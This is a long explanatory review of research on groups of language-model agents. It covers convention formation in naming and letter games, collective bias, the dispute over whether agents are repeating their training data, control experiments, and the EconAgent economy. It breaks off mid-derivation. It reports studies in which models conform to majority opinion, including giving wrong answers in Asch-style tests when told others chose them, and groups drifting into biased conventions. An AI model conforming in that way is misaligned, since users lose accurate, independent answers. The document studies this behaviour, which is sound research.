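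OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached consensus in 129 of 180 games. Six older open models did so in only 165 of 2,160 games, which covered a wider range of conditions. Sol followed the majority of its neighbours more closely and stuck with its own colour less often. But when the network consisted of nine tight clusters of four and agents couldn't send messages, Sol never reached consensus. An agent that follows the majority of its neighbours can keep its cluster red while most of the network is blue.

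De Marzo says in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) that goals or rewards "would be expected to make coordination easier". The results for the open models suggest that this depends on whether the rewards favour the same option for every agent.

Agents can also change one another's minds with arguments. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, that exchanged short messages with reasons over eight rounds. They fitted an Ising-type model to the agents' changes of opinion, and it predicted what agents would do on new questions and in new kinds of network. The groups were on the ordered side of the transition, where opinions tend to line up, but some still weakened or overturned their initial majority. On mathematics questions, agents with the correct answer influenced the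 others more than agents with the wrong one did. When one option is better supported, the outcome depends on more than the size of the majority.

### Is the agreement emergent?

Like the letter game, the experiment with k and z shows the broken symmetry that interested Anderson. It also has a phase transition, which is a property of the group. An agent with β = 1.1 behaves much like one with β = 0.9, but large groups of each kind end up in different states.

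The result fits Krakauer and colleagues' definition well, provided that the current value of m is enough to predict its later values. Two numbers, m and β, replace a long list of individual choices, and the pull of the majority is the local mechanism. The time that GPT-4 Turbo groups took to agree closely followed a Curie-Weiss model with β = 3.75. For this task, a simple rule can replace each agent, and most of the language model's knowledge doesn't affect the outcome.

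The same success counts against weak emergence in Bedau's sense. A researcher can show a single agent invented lists, measure its curve and calculate whether a group of such agents would agree, without running the group. But from an even start, the equation gives each side an equal chance of winning, and the only known way to find out which one will win is to follow the run choice by choice.

The experiment doesn't meet the strict definition from social physics either, because that requires local interaction and every agent saw the whole group's opinions. In Jones and colleagues' network games, agents saw only their neighbours, but the incentive was global because their payoff depended on unanimity across the network. The letter game kept both interaction and incentives local, so it is still the stronger example in this respect.

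The conformity probably came from training, because the original prompt didn't ask for it and the more capable models still conformed when the wording changed. Models can also conform without a real group. Dolan describes a separate study, based on Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which models that judged the length of lines perfectly on their own began to give wrong answers when told that other participants had given them. It is unclear whether models picked up this tendency from human writing or from later training to be agreeable.

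Training can't have determined which of the two sides won, however, because the labels kept changing and the group started evenly split. One side gained an early lead by chance, and the majority force then amplified it. When the options have meaning, training can also influence which side wins. In the study of nine models, groups running on Gemma 3 27B always ended up favouring "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", whichever side had the majority at the start.

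## Whether agents are repeating their training data

A group of agents may agree because the underlying model was trained on text about groups that agree. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to the letter-game study soon after it appeared. The researchers who ran the game replied in August 2025. The dispute depends largely on what the agents saw and how they responded, and several later experiments are relevant to it.

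### How the groups behaved

In the letter game, randomly paired agents earn points for naming the same letter and remember their last five games. The prompt left out the population and described a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2", so an agent's log listed every game as one against Player 2 even though its partner kept changing. The program shuffled the list of letters for every agent in every game, so agents couldn't agree simply by taking the first letter on the list.

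*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* reports that groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter, in about as many rounds as groups of 24. Some letters won more often than others, and the most frequent winners differed between models. This pattern is hard to trace with ten letters, so Ashery and colleagues ran each model 40 times with only Q and M.

They also tested how firmly a group held to its letter. They filled every agent's memory with successes on one letter, made some of the agents play the other letter in every game, and counted how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest.

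| Model | Lone agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Lone agents of all four models were close to indifferent, but for three of the models, groups clearly favoured M, which is collective bias. The evidence for Claude is weaker, since its groups split 26 to 14, and 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Experiments with people have put the tipping point for committed minorities at about 25% of the group, while among these models it ranged from 0% to 67%.

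To find the source of the bias, Ashery and colleagues measured how a Llama 3.1 agent responded to each possible memory. After one match, it repeated its letter 99.4% of the time. After one mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. After two mismatches, it treated the two letters differently. If it had played M and then Q, it chose M next in 85% of cases, but if it had played Q and then M, it chose Q next in only 45%.

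### Did the program force the agents to agree?

In the classic naming game, simple artificial agents each keep a list of words. After a failed game, the listener adds the word it just heard. After a success, both partners delete every word except the one that matched. Barrie and Törnberg argue that a line of the study's code hard-codes this rule. If the rule governed the language-model agents, the program itself would make a successful letter more likely to succeed again, and the model's choice of that letter would be trivial.

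The study's description doesn't fit this account. Deletion appears there only for the theoretical model, a simulation with simple agents used for comparison. The language-model agents received a plain log of their recent games, including failures. One of the Llama 3.1 memories that Ashery and colleagues tested contains a mismatch followed by a match on M, but under the deletion rule the match would have removed the other letter from memory. So the disputed line may well belong to the theoretical model.

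Oddly, Flint Ashery and colleagues don't say this in their reply. They seem to admit that the rule applied to the language models too, writing that it is "an integral part of this paradigm and is implemented accordingly". The published exchange leaves the matter unresolved.

Whether agents are repeating their training data matters a good deal for agreement, because simple agents following the deletion rule reach global agreement without a language model. It matters much less for collective bias. As Flint Ashery and colleagues point out, deletion treats all letters alike, so it can't explain why M won all 40 times.

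### Does the model recognise the game?

Barrie and Törnberg's main argument is that agents may be reproducing their training data, a problem known as data leakage. In a coordination game, players benefit from making the same choice. A model may have learned in training that players should repeat a successful choice and that these games tend to end in agreement. If it recognises the game, it may follow that pattern.

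Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognised the game by showing 14 of them the rules from the original prompt, ten times each. They asked whether the setup resembled a known theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge "globally". GPT-4.1 sorted the answers, and Barrie and Törnberg checked the results by hand. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted the final outcome correctly, and the models identified the general type of game rather than the naming game itself.

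*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, reports in its September 2026 version that six recent models could identify the purpose of an experiment from its instructions in 65.2% of cases, and in about 63% for the handful of coordination games in the sample. Older models did so in 50.8% of cases in a pilot review of 39 papers, although part of the increase may come from the different selection of studies.

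But a model that can identify an experiment when asked about it may not use that knowledge while playing. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested models on 30 social experiments and found that those that judged the effects accurately did not reliably reproduce them when simulating the participants.

Researchers can also look for signs of recall while the agents play. *Machine Spirits* (2026) studied agents that forecast prices in simulated asset markets, and searched their written reasons for terms from the original research. OpenAI's o3 gave the most cause for suspicion. Most of the terms appeared only once or twice in its 1,800 explanations. "Laboratory" appeared 311 times, but in the context of how to maximise earnings. Searching the explanations examines the behaviour in question more directly than a quiz does, but an agent can use something it has read without mentioning it.

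Barrie and Törnberg's title makes a more careful claim than that leakage caused the agreement. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same observations, so that no amount of the same data can favour one over the other. In terms of probability, let A be the explanation that agents work out a convention among themselves, B the explanation that they reproduce known results, and D the data. Then

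P(A|D)/P(B|D) = [P(D|A)/P(D|B)] × [P(A)/P(B)].

If both explanations make the data equally likely, the first factor on the right is 1, and the data shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about which explanation is correct. This seems about right for the bare fact that groups agree. Extending the claim to collective bias and committed minorities requires specifying what the agents are supposed to be reproducing, which Barrie and Törnberg don't do in much detail.

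### The replies and the assumptions they target

The leakage argument assumes that agents can predict the game's outcome from their training data. Flint Ashery and colleagues respond that the agents mistake it for a two-player game. They asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. In Barrie and Törnberg's test, too, most of the answers about "global" convergence described two players converging with each other.

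So the agents were probably not recalling what happens in large populations. But the models in this test saw only the rules. An agent in the middle of a game also has a log, in which Player 2 may behave erratically, and it could revise its view. Several people who played a laboratory version of the game guessed that their partner had changed.

The argument also holds only if a strategy learned from the literature would bring the group to agreement. GPT-4.1's answer in the original test was that rational players would "lock in" their first success. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that locking in would prevent global agreement, because different pairs succeed with different letters.

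A more flexible strategy has the same problem. Suppose agents repeat their letter after a match and take their partner's letter after a mismatch, as Llama 3.1 nearly always did in its second game. When an agent that plays Q meets one that plays M, they swap letters, and when two agents with the same letter meet, both keep it. The number of Q players never changes, so a group that starts with 12 of each will always have 12 of each. The agreement must therefore come from agents departing from this strategy, including when they have longer memories.

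Flint Ashery and colleagues chose the game partly because no letter is correct, so an agent can't take the choice between Q and M from the literature. They contrast it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In informal tests, most models' answers attributed their choices in that game to published research.

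Knowing that the group will agree doesn't help an agent choose a letter. If ten letters are equally likely to win, identifying the winner takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. The agents have to get that information from one another or from a preference they all share.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue from the experiments with committed agents that a committed minority could not have converted the other agents if they had been following a script towards a fixed outcome. This argument works better against a script that names a particular letter than against a familiar strategy, such as playing whatever recent partners have played.

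Suppose each ordinary agent plays the letter that most of its last five partners used. If a share p of the group currently plays the new letter, the chance that at least three of five partners did so is

f(p) = 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵.

When a share c of the agents is committed, the new letter keeps spreading as long as c + (1 − c)f(p) exceeds p. In a large group, this is true at every stage once c is above about 16.5%. Claude's groups needed 5 committed agents out of 24, or 21%, whichever letter was in place, so their tipping point is close to that of a very simple strategy. But the strategy treats both letters alike, so it can't explain why Llama 3.1 groups needed ten committed agents to give up M and none to give up Q.

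Flint Ashery and colleagues see the Llama 3.1 result as a direct challenge to the leakage argument, and describe the group as spontaneously losing its consensus. However, the researchers had written the consensus on Q into the agents' memories, and groups that started with empty memories chose M every time. The result still counts against the idea that the agents were following a strategy remembered from training data, since every agent had a record of unbroken success with Q and the group abandoned it anyway. It is weaker evidence if the model has a bias towards M that successes with Q don't fully override.

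### Four things that training can supply

A model can bring at least four things from its training to a game like this, though both sides write about data leakage as one thing. One is a preference for certain tokens, the letters or pieces of words that a model builds its text from.

| What training supplies | What it would be in the letter game | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A remembered outcome | "Groups in this game end up agreeing" | Agents don't know that they belong to a group |
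| A remembered strategy | "Repeat a choice that worked" | Agents drop a choice that keeps working |
| A general habit | Going along with what others have just said | Agents take little notice of their partners |
| A token preference | Leaning towards M | All letters win equally often |

The agents' replies nearly rule out the possibility that they are repeating an outcome remembered from training. An agent that believes it has one opponent isn't aiming for agreement among 24, and it wouldn't know which letter to aim for. The group doesn't need such knowledge either. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaced the agents in a two-word naming game with a policy that gives the probability of each word for each possible memory. The policy closely reproduced the behaviour of the real groups. It contains no prediction about how the game will end, although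 the model that supplied the probabilities may have learned one.

Agents may have learned to repeat successful choices from texts about coordination games, and nothing in the replies rules this out. Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that agents could naturally infer this strategy from the prompt anyway, and that the strategy would not be enough to make the whole group agree. Both points seem right, but it remains unclear how much of their play the agents recalled and how much they worked out from the rules.

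In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tried to detect recall by changing the payoffs of familiar games so that the well-known result was no longer the best strategy. In one version of the ultimatum game, rejecting an offer was worth 40 points, so a responder should accept only offers above that. Of twelve models, one put its acceptance threshold where the payoffs required. Another developed a clear threshold only after the payoffs changed, and put it where human players typically do, which looks like recall. Three never developed a threshold, so an agent that ignores the payoffs may have no strategy rather than a remembered one.

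None of the replies rules out a general habit such as conformity. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes a naming game without rewards, in which groups of GPT-4o agents still agreed on a label that no agent had favoured at the start. The game had no payoffs to signal that it was a coordination game, so the agents may simply have picked up the words they saw others use.

The letter-game study gives some evidence about where such responsiveness comes from. Ashery and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 that had been pre-trained to predict text but not trained to follow instructions. They concluded that instruction training doesn't cause collective bias, because the pre-trained model also developed a bias once it had a memory.

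In the same data, the pre-trained model responded only weakly to its partner. After a match on one option, it repeated that option 69% of the time, and after a match on the other, only 47%. The finished model repeated its letter after a match in at least 99% of cases. Agents may learn to respond this strongly to their partners mostly in the later stage of training. The comparison is loose, because the pre-trained model chose between two random strings and the finished model chose between Q and M.

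Testing agents on new material doesn't rule out that they learned the behavior in training. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, examined agents that coordinated on a public wiki using a marker taken from a task prompt written in May 2026. The marker cannot have come from the training data, as Lütje observes, but the tendency to form such markers may have. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) approaches the same problem by comparing a textbook conformity experiment with an otherwise identical one that uses invented content.

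The agents' preference for M is probably the clearest effect of training in the letter game. The rules treat Q and M alike and the program shuffled the list, so M's advantage must come from the model, perhaps in combination with the wording of the prompt. Tests of lone agents missed the preference because they measured only the first choice, while the preference appears when an agent remembers particular results, such as two mismatches in a row.

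Ashery and colleagues also replaced the letters with random six-character strings, chosen so that lone agents had almost no initial preference. Groups of Llama 3 agents still favoured one string over the other. The model is unlikely to have learned this bias from published research, because the strings are meaningless.

Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias is hard to reduce to data leakage or to fixed biases from training. This is reasonable for fixed biases. But a preference that depends on the agent's memory was still in the model before the game, and interaction created the memories in which that preference mattered. *Group size effects and collective misalignment* (2025), a follow-up to the letter game, reports that the outcome also depends on the size of the group.

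Agents can also coordinate largely because they share preferences. Bin Tareaf ran a naming game with the same group size, number of names and memory length as the original. When every agent saw the names in the same order, they agreed mainly because they preferred the same names, with little negotiation. When each agent saw the names in its own order, groups in seven of eight models still agreed but took one and a half to two and a half times as long. In the eighth, they no longer agreed reliably.

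The change of order wasn't the only difference, because the program also began to replace unreadable answers with a random name instead of the first one on the list. Still, the result partly supports both sides. Agents that share a preference can look as if they were negotiating, and most can also negotiate when the preference helps them less. Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the beginning, so their groups already faced the harder version.

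### People who have read the research

People also learn from social science. Barrie and Törnberg report that, in earlier research, economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games, meaning that no player could gain by changing their choice alone. They call this "a human form of 'data leakage'", and quote the sociologist Anthony Giddens's view that the concepts of social science can enter into the practices they describe. The students may have differed from other people before they studied economics, so the finding doesn't show that reading about games changed how they played. But a convention among economists would still be real even if they had read about conventions.

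How serious leakage is depends on what one wants to learn from the agents. Barrie and Törnberg ask what it would take to believe that agents organise themselves "in ways similar to human populations". Leakage is serious for that purpose because a simulation that repeats published findings adds no evidence about people. They doubt that disguising the game would help, and think one would need a game that no model has seen, which is difficult to invent if it must also reveal something interesting about human behaviour.

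Ashery and colleagues say they don't treat their agents as stand-ins for people. They want to know what groups of agents do, and deployed agents will also be shaped by their training. If a model trained on other texts settled on Q instead of M, that would be a finding about groups of that model, not a reason to discard the experiment.

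## Control experiments that separate interaction from shared origin

Copies of one model can agree without any contact because they all learned the same things. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls and got 42 in 78% of them. For numbers from 1 to 10, 97% of the answers were 7. Two calls that picked evenly from 100 numbers would match 1% of the time, but two GPT-4o calls match at least 61% of the time (0.78²) because the same model is answering the same prompt.

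A group's agreement is not evidence of interaction until researchers have tested the same agents without contact, which removes the interaction but keeps everything the agents have in common. Other controls let the agents interact but remove something they share, or change only which agents each one hears from.

### Twenty agents that never meet

Suppose 20 copies of a model choose between A and B, and a lone copy picks A with probability 0.8. This is a realistic figure, since GPT-4o answered "heads" in 85% of Jang and colleagues' coin flips. If the copies choose independently, 16 of them pick A on average, and any two agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The chance that exactly k of them pick A is

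P(k) = C(20,k) · 0.8ᵏ · 0.2²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of 20.

| Agents choosing A | Chance without any contact |
|---|---|
| 16 or more | 63% |
| 18 or more | 21% |
| 19 or more | 6.9% |
| All 20 | 1.2% |

Isolated agents would end with 18 on A one time in five, so the same result in an interacting group doesn't show that interaction had an effect. A single unanimous group is some evidence that it did. If nine groups out of ten are unanimous, independent choice is no longer a serious explanation, because it would produce an average of only about 0.1 unanimous groups in ten.

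The calculation is very sensitive to the baseline. If a researcher makes 50 calls and gets A in 40 of them, the true probability of A could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.91, and the chance of unanimity anywhere from 0.06% to 15%. With 1,000 calls and the same share of A, the range for unanimity shrinks to between 0.6% and 2.1%.

When a model's weights are public, researchers can compute the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, did this for numbers by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that spell each number and the probability that the model then stops. Without the last factor, the answer "17" would also count as an answer of "1". When Ansari asked one small Gemma 3 model for a number from 1 to 30 and began the reply with "Answer:", the probability of 17 was 1.000 to three decimals. A group of any realistic size running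 on that model with that prompt would be unanimous without interacting.

Even an exact baseline can mislead if the prompt varies. For example, each group might get a different wording, with 80% of wordings making every agent choose A and the rest making every agent choose B. Testing lone agents across all the wordings would again give 0.8, but every group would be unanimous without contact. It is therefore safer to run groups of isolated agents, with the same prompts and number of turns as the interacting groups, than to calculate the baseline by multiplying an average probability.

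If the interacting groups still agree more often, contact made a difference, but the comparison doesn't show what kind, because isolation also removes every situation that contact creates. In the letter game, the preference for M appeared only in agents that remembered particular results, and they may have needed a real partner or only something to read.

### Messages from the wrong group

To separate the effects of interaction from those of shared origin, researchers can replace the messages agents receive from one another with messages from another source. In an invented example, suppose that interacting groups settle on Q in half of all runs and on M in the other half. In the control, each agent receives moves recorded in a different, randomly chosen run. Each agent reads as much as before, in the same style, but about half of the agents read mostly Q and half mostly M, and no agent's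 moves reach the others. If the agents no longer agree, the original agreement depended on their responding to one another.

If all 20 agents read the same recording, it becomes a new common cause, and they may agree because they copied it. If the program shuffles messages only between rounds of the same group, every message still carries that group's letter, so the control removes little besides the order of events. Permutation tests for synergy also shuffle, but they shuffle the data after the run.

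Researchers can run a control experiment with fewer resources by showing invented messages to single agents, as Itkin did with lists of opinions. They then have to calculate whether the agents' reactions would lead a group to agree, or test this in a real group.

### Different names for the options

Giving all the agents new options may only replace one shared preference with another. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. In the letter game, groups still developed a bias when the options were random strings.

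Swapping the labels separately for each agent works better, as De Marzo and colleagues did with k and z. In the 20-agent design, if the 80% preference is for the label "A" and a coin toss decides which option carries that label for each agent, each agent is equally likely to pick either option. The chance of accidental unanimity then falls from 1.2% to about 1 in 524,000.

Swapping in new names doesn't hide the structure of the game, as Barrie and Törnberg warn. It also doesn't work when the options have meanings, because an agent that prefers renewable energy to fossil fuels will do so under any label.

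### Groups of different models

Using a different model for each agent removes the effects of any one model's peculiarities, but how much this removes depends on the question. Jang and colleagues also asked five other model families for a number from 1 to 100, and each family had a different most common answer (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1). For numbers from 1 to 10, however, Ansari found that 7 was the most likely answer in 28 of 33 tests of instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests).

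In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name one item from each of 95 categories and, in a separate prompt, to pick any word. Each model answered each prompt up to eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the answers when models could pick any word. If twenty different models each answered "oak" with probability 0.95, they would all answer "oak" 36% of the time without any contact with each other. Models that avoid the most common answer also tend to share a second choice. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

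People have common favourites too. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) cites a YouTube channel's informal poll of 200,000 people, who tended to pick 7, 37, 73 and 77. But Parikh found that the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that allowed a comparison. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) also found that answers to creativity tests were much more alike across different models than across different people.

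How similar models appear also depends on the null model used for comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original test was too easy because it compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. A fairer null would use answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Parikh, whose method counts exact matches between single words, reports that some of the effect survives a stricter null. Experiments on agents likewise need the isolated groups to work on the same task as the interacting groups.

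Suppose that ten of the 20 agents in the worked design run on a model that picks A with probability 0.8, and ten on a model that picks B with probability 0.8. Without interaction, they would all pick the same option about once in 45 million trials, so a consensus would be strong evidence of interaction. A failure to agree would be harder to interpret, because mixing models changes the starting preferences and may also change how the agents respond to one another's messages.

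### Changing who meets whom

Another control is to keep the agents the same and change which ones interact. If the same agents, with the same prompts, agree in one network and stay divided in another, shared origin can't explain the difference, since it is the same in both. For example, in the network games by Jones and colleagues, the model that usually reached consensus never did so in tight clusters without messages. The control is less clean when an agent with more neighbours also gets a longer prompt, because the longer prompt itself could change the agent's behaviour.

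Itkin applied this control to Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents where word of a party had spread to 13 of them. Itkin asked a DeepSeek model whether agents would pass the invitation on, fitted a simple rule to its answers, and ran the rule on a network of acquaintances. With about six acquaintances each, an average of 11.4 agents heard of the party. When every informed agent could talk to everyone, all 25 heard of it, so the limited spread came from the network. However, Itkin didn't have the town's real network, and the result ranged from about 7 agents when each agent had four acquaintances to 19 when each had ten. The runs also used the fitted rule in place of live agents, so they don't show how live agents would react to a different network.

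### Unfamiliar games and restricted training

The controls described so far do not stop agents from using a strategy described in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg propose using an entirely new game, which would make a memorised result useless, although agents could still apply general habits to it. Bin Tareaf took a partial step towards this by changing the payoffs.

Restricting the training data would be more thorough. Training a model only on text from before the 1990s would exclude descriptions of the naming game, though the text would still contain a great deal about people who coordinate. Barrie and Törnberg consider data leakage "intractable" in such simulations without strict control over the training data. Neither they nor Ashery and colleagues tested a model trained on restricted data.

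A more practical approach compares versions of one model from different stages of its training. Jang and colleagues did this with OLMo-2, whose developers have released every stage. They asked each version to draw at random from a stated set of probabilities, then measured the total variation distance between the answers and those probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where p(x) is the share of answers that were x and q(x) is the share requested. A value of 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, which had only learned to predict text. It rose to 0.32 after training on example answers, to 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and to 0.44 after a last stage that rewarded correct ones.

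More training of any kind might have had the same effect, so Jang and colleagues also compared three versions of Qwen2.5. The base model scored 0.20. A version trained on trillions more tokens, but not to follow instructions, scored 0.17, and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.54. Similarly, in all 15 of Ansari's pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned one was further from an even spread. Learning to follow instructions seems to be a large part of why copies answer alike.

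All of these tests used lone agents. For groups, the closest test is Ashery and colleagues' experiment with the base version of Llama 3.1. Its agents developed a collective bias but responded only weakly to their partners. Comparing base and tuned models fairly is hard because base models don't reliably follow instructions. Ansari had to give the base models two worked examples that the tuned models didn't get.

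### Looking for recognition inside the model

Barrie and Törnberg suggest two ways to check, without asking the model, whether it recognises an experiment. One is to examine the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can interpret some of these features. If a feature that usually responds to discussions of coordination games is also active while an agent chooses a letter, the agent has probably identified the type of game.

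This still wouldn't show that recognition affected the choice. A better test would suppress the feature and check whether the group still agreed. Both tests require access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models don't provide.

The other method is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of T tokens it is

PPL = exp[−(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)],

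where the probability is the one that the model gives to each token after reading those before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. An unusually low value suggests that the model has seen the text before.

Perplexity mostly measures how familiar the wording is. New instructions can score low if their wording is plain, and a well-known game can score high if someone describes it in unusual language. Barrie and Törnberg call it "an open question" whether either method would help with simulations of interacting agents.

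### An economy run by coin flips

A null model can also remove the agents' decisions. EconAgent is a simulated economy in which each household is a GPT agent that decides every month whether to work and how much to spend. Its published results reproduce two regularities of real economies, Okun's law (output falls when unemployment rises) and the Phillips curve (inflation tends to be lower when unemployment is higher). In a preprint, the independent researcher Itkin rebuilt the economy and used a coin flip to decide whether each household worked.

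The published correlation for Okun's law is −0.918, and the coin flips gave −0.998. The reason is how the simulation computes output. Output Y is almost exactly a straight-line function of the number of households at work, L, so Y ≈ a + bL. With N households, unemployment is u = 1 − L/N. Substituting for L gives

Y ≈ a + bN(1 − u).

In EconAgent, output must fall as unemployment rises, regardless of how agents decide whether to work. Itkin concludes that Okun's law is an accounting identity in this simulation, so reproducing it reveals nothing about the agents.

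EconAgent's Phillips curve has a published correlation of −0.619, although wages in the model respond to imbalances between supply and demand for goods and have no direct link to employment. Itkin replaced the agents with a simple rule that had twelve adjustable numbers. The correlation was about −0.57 when the rule made households more willing to work as prices rose, and it almost vanished without that link.

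Itkin then fitted the same kind of rule to real decisions by a DeepSeek model. When the prompt asked the model to reason first, the correlation was −0.73 or −0.66, depending on the wording. Without reasoning, it was −0.43 or +0.04. So the Phillips curve depends on how the agents decide, and its strength varies with the model and the prompt.

A pattern that depends on the agents' decisions may not depend on their interaction. Every household responds to the same prices, which are a common cause of their behaviour, but the households' decisions also affect those prices. Replaying recorded prices to the agents would show how much of the pattern depends on that feedback.

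The evidence on the Phillips curve is also weaker than the evidence on Okun's law, because it comes from fitted rules and a different model in a rebuilt economy. Itkin wrote predictions in advance but stored them with the results, so readers can't confirm from the record which came first. The coin-flip result also depends on the rebuilt economy, but not on a language model.

Sometimes a group pattern appears only after a change in the environment. Itkin fitted simple traders to decisions by DeepSeek and GPT-4o and put them in a small simulated market. Extreme price changes were no more common than in a bell curve until Itkin made each trade move the price more. The same traders then produced the frequent extremes typical of real markets.

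### How researchers validate their simulations

Few simulations are tested this strictly. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to reproduce human social behaviour. For validation, 15 relied only on subjective judgements, such as a person's opinion that the agents seemed believable, and 22 relied mainly on them. Some researchers used a language model as the judge.

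About half of the studies objectively compared their results with outside data, but they often compared the wrong thing. Showing that simulated posts read like human posts does little to validate a simulation of how a platform's algorithm affects its users. Larooij and Törnberg would rather compare how users share posts or form ties. They also point out that different mechanisms can produce the same large-scale pattern, so even a good match doesn't identify the cause.

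One person classified all the studies. The search dates from March 2025, so practice may have improved since. Törnberg is also one of the two critics who raised the data-leakage objection, but others share the concern. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) still describes validation methods for such simulations as "nascent", and *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for stricter checks.

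Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how well simulations resemble human societies, and found that 14 of the studies used resemblance to a well-known social pattern as a main form of validation. Any well-known pattern is probably in a model's training data, so data leakage could produce the resemblance. Okun's law is also well known, and in EconAgent coin flips are enough to reproduce it.

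## Why group outcomes are hard to trace to individual agents

Control experiments can show that interaction produced a pattern without showing what each agent contributed to it. Changing what a group does, or finding the agent behind a failure, requires tracing the group's behavior back to its members. The simplest approach is to test one agent alone and expect the group to behave the same way. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in the letter game, using pairs of words such as "her" and "his" instead of letters (*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*).

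### How interaction changes a preference

The experiment covered eleven word pairs and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The rules were the same as in the original game, and each group again ran on a single model. The single-agent baseline was the probability that an agent with an empty memory would choose each word. For every model and word pair, Flint and colleagues ran a simulated group of 24 agents 1,000 times and counted how often each word won.

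GPT-4o and Llama departed from the baseline in similar ways. Interaction can amplify a preference that lone agents already have, create a new one, or reverse one. Lone agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups agreed on "Mexican" even more often. Lone agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African". Lone agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups favoured "gay".

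The outcome also depends on group size. When GPT-4o groups chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 62.6% of the time at the smallest of four group sizes, then 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as the groups grew. In Llama, the reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more, so tests of one agent and a group of four would give the same answer but wrongly predict the outcome for a group of 24.

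In most cases, a large enough group always settles on the same word, but the size needed varies widely. Two Llama agents are enough when the choice is between "short" and "tall", while QwQ groups choosing between "Black" and "White" need about 10,000.

### The first choice and the full table

An invented game shows how neutral agents can produce a biased group. Suppose agents choose between two words, M and Q, and remember only their last game. Their first choice is a fair coin toss. After a match, they repeat their word. After a mismatch, they choose M with probability 0.6 and Q with probability 0.4, whatever they played before.

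If a share p of a large group plays M in one round, then p² of the agents match on M and 2p(1 − p) have a mismatch. The share playing M in the next round is

p² + 0.6 × 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p).

The last term is positive while both words are in use, so M's share rises every round, from 50% to 55%, then 60%, then 65%, until every agent uses it. Nobody could have predicted this from the agents' first choices, because they prefer M only after a mismatch.

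The same rule gives a different result in a group of two. Half of the pairs match in their first game, with M and Q equally likely, and stick with that choice. The others keep playing until they match, and 69% of them end up on M. Overall, about 60% of pairs end up on M, because chance often decides the outcome before the preference has had much effect.

If the first choice now favours Q by 60% to 40%, Q wins in 51% of pairs, but a large group still ends up on M. The winner changes with group size, as it does in Llama, even though agents behave the same way in pairs and in large groups.

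Llama's rule is more complicated because its agents remember up to five games. With two words, each game has four possible results, so an agent can have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues prompted the model with each one and recorded the probability it gave each word. The resulting table fully describes how an agent chooses words in this game. The single-agent baseline is the table's entry for an empty memory.

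Their simulated agents looked up each move in this table, which made groups of 10,000 feasible. The results above therefore depend on whether the simulated agents behave like the real model. In three test cases, groups of live agents agreed on each word about as often as the simulated groups did, across a range of sizes. Flint and colleagues also asked Phi-4 for 1,000 live answers at each of 64 memories. The answers differed significantly from the table at four of the 64, using a 5% level at which chance alone would produce about three differences.

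For very large groups, one doesn't even need random draws. Let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after playing an agent with memory j. Then

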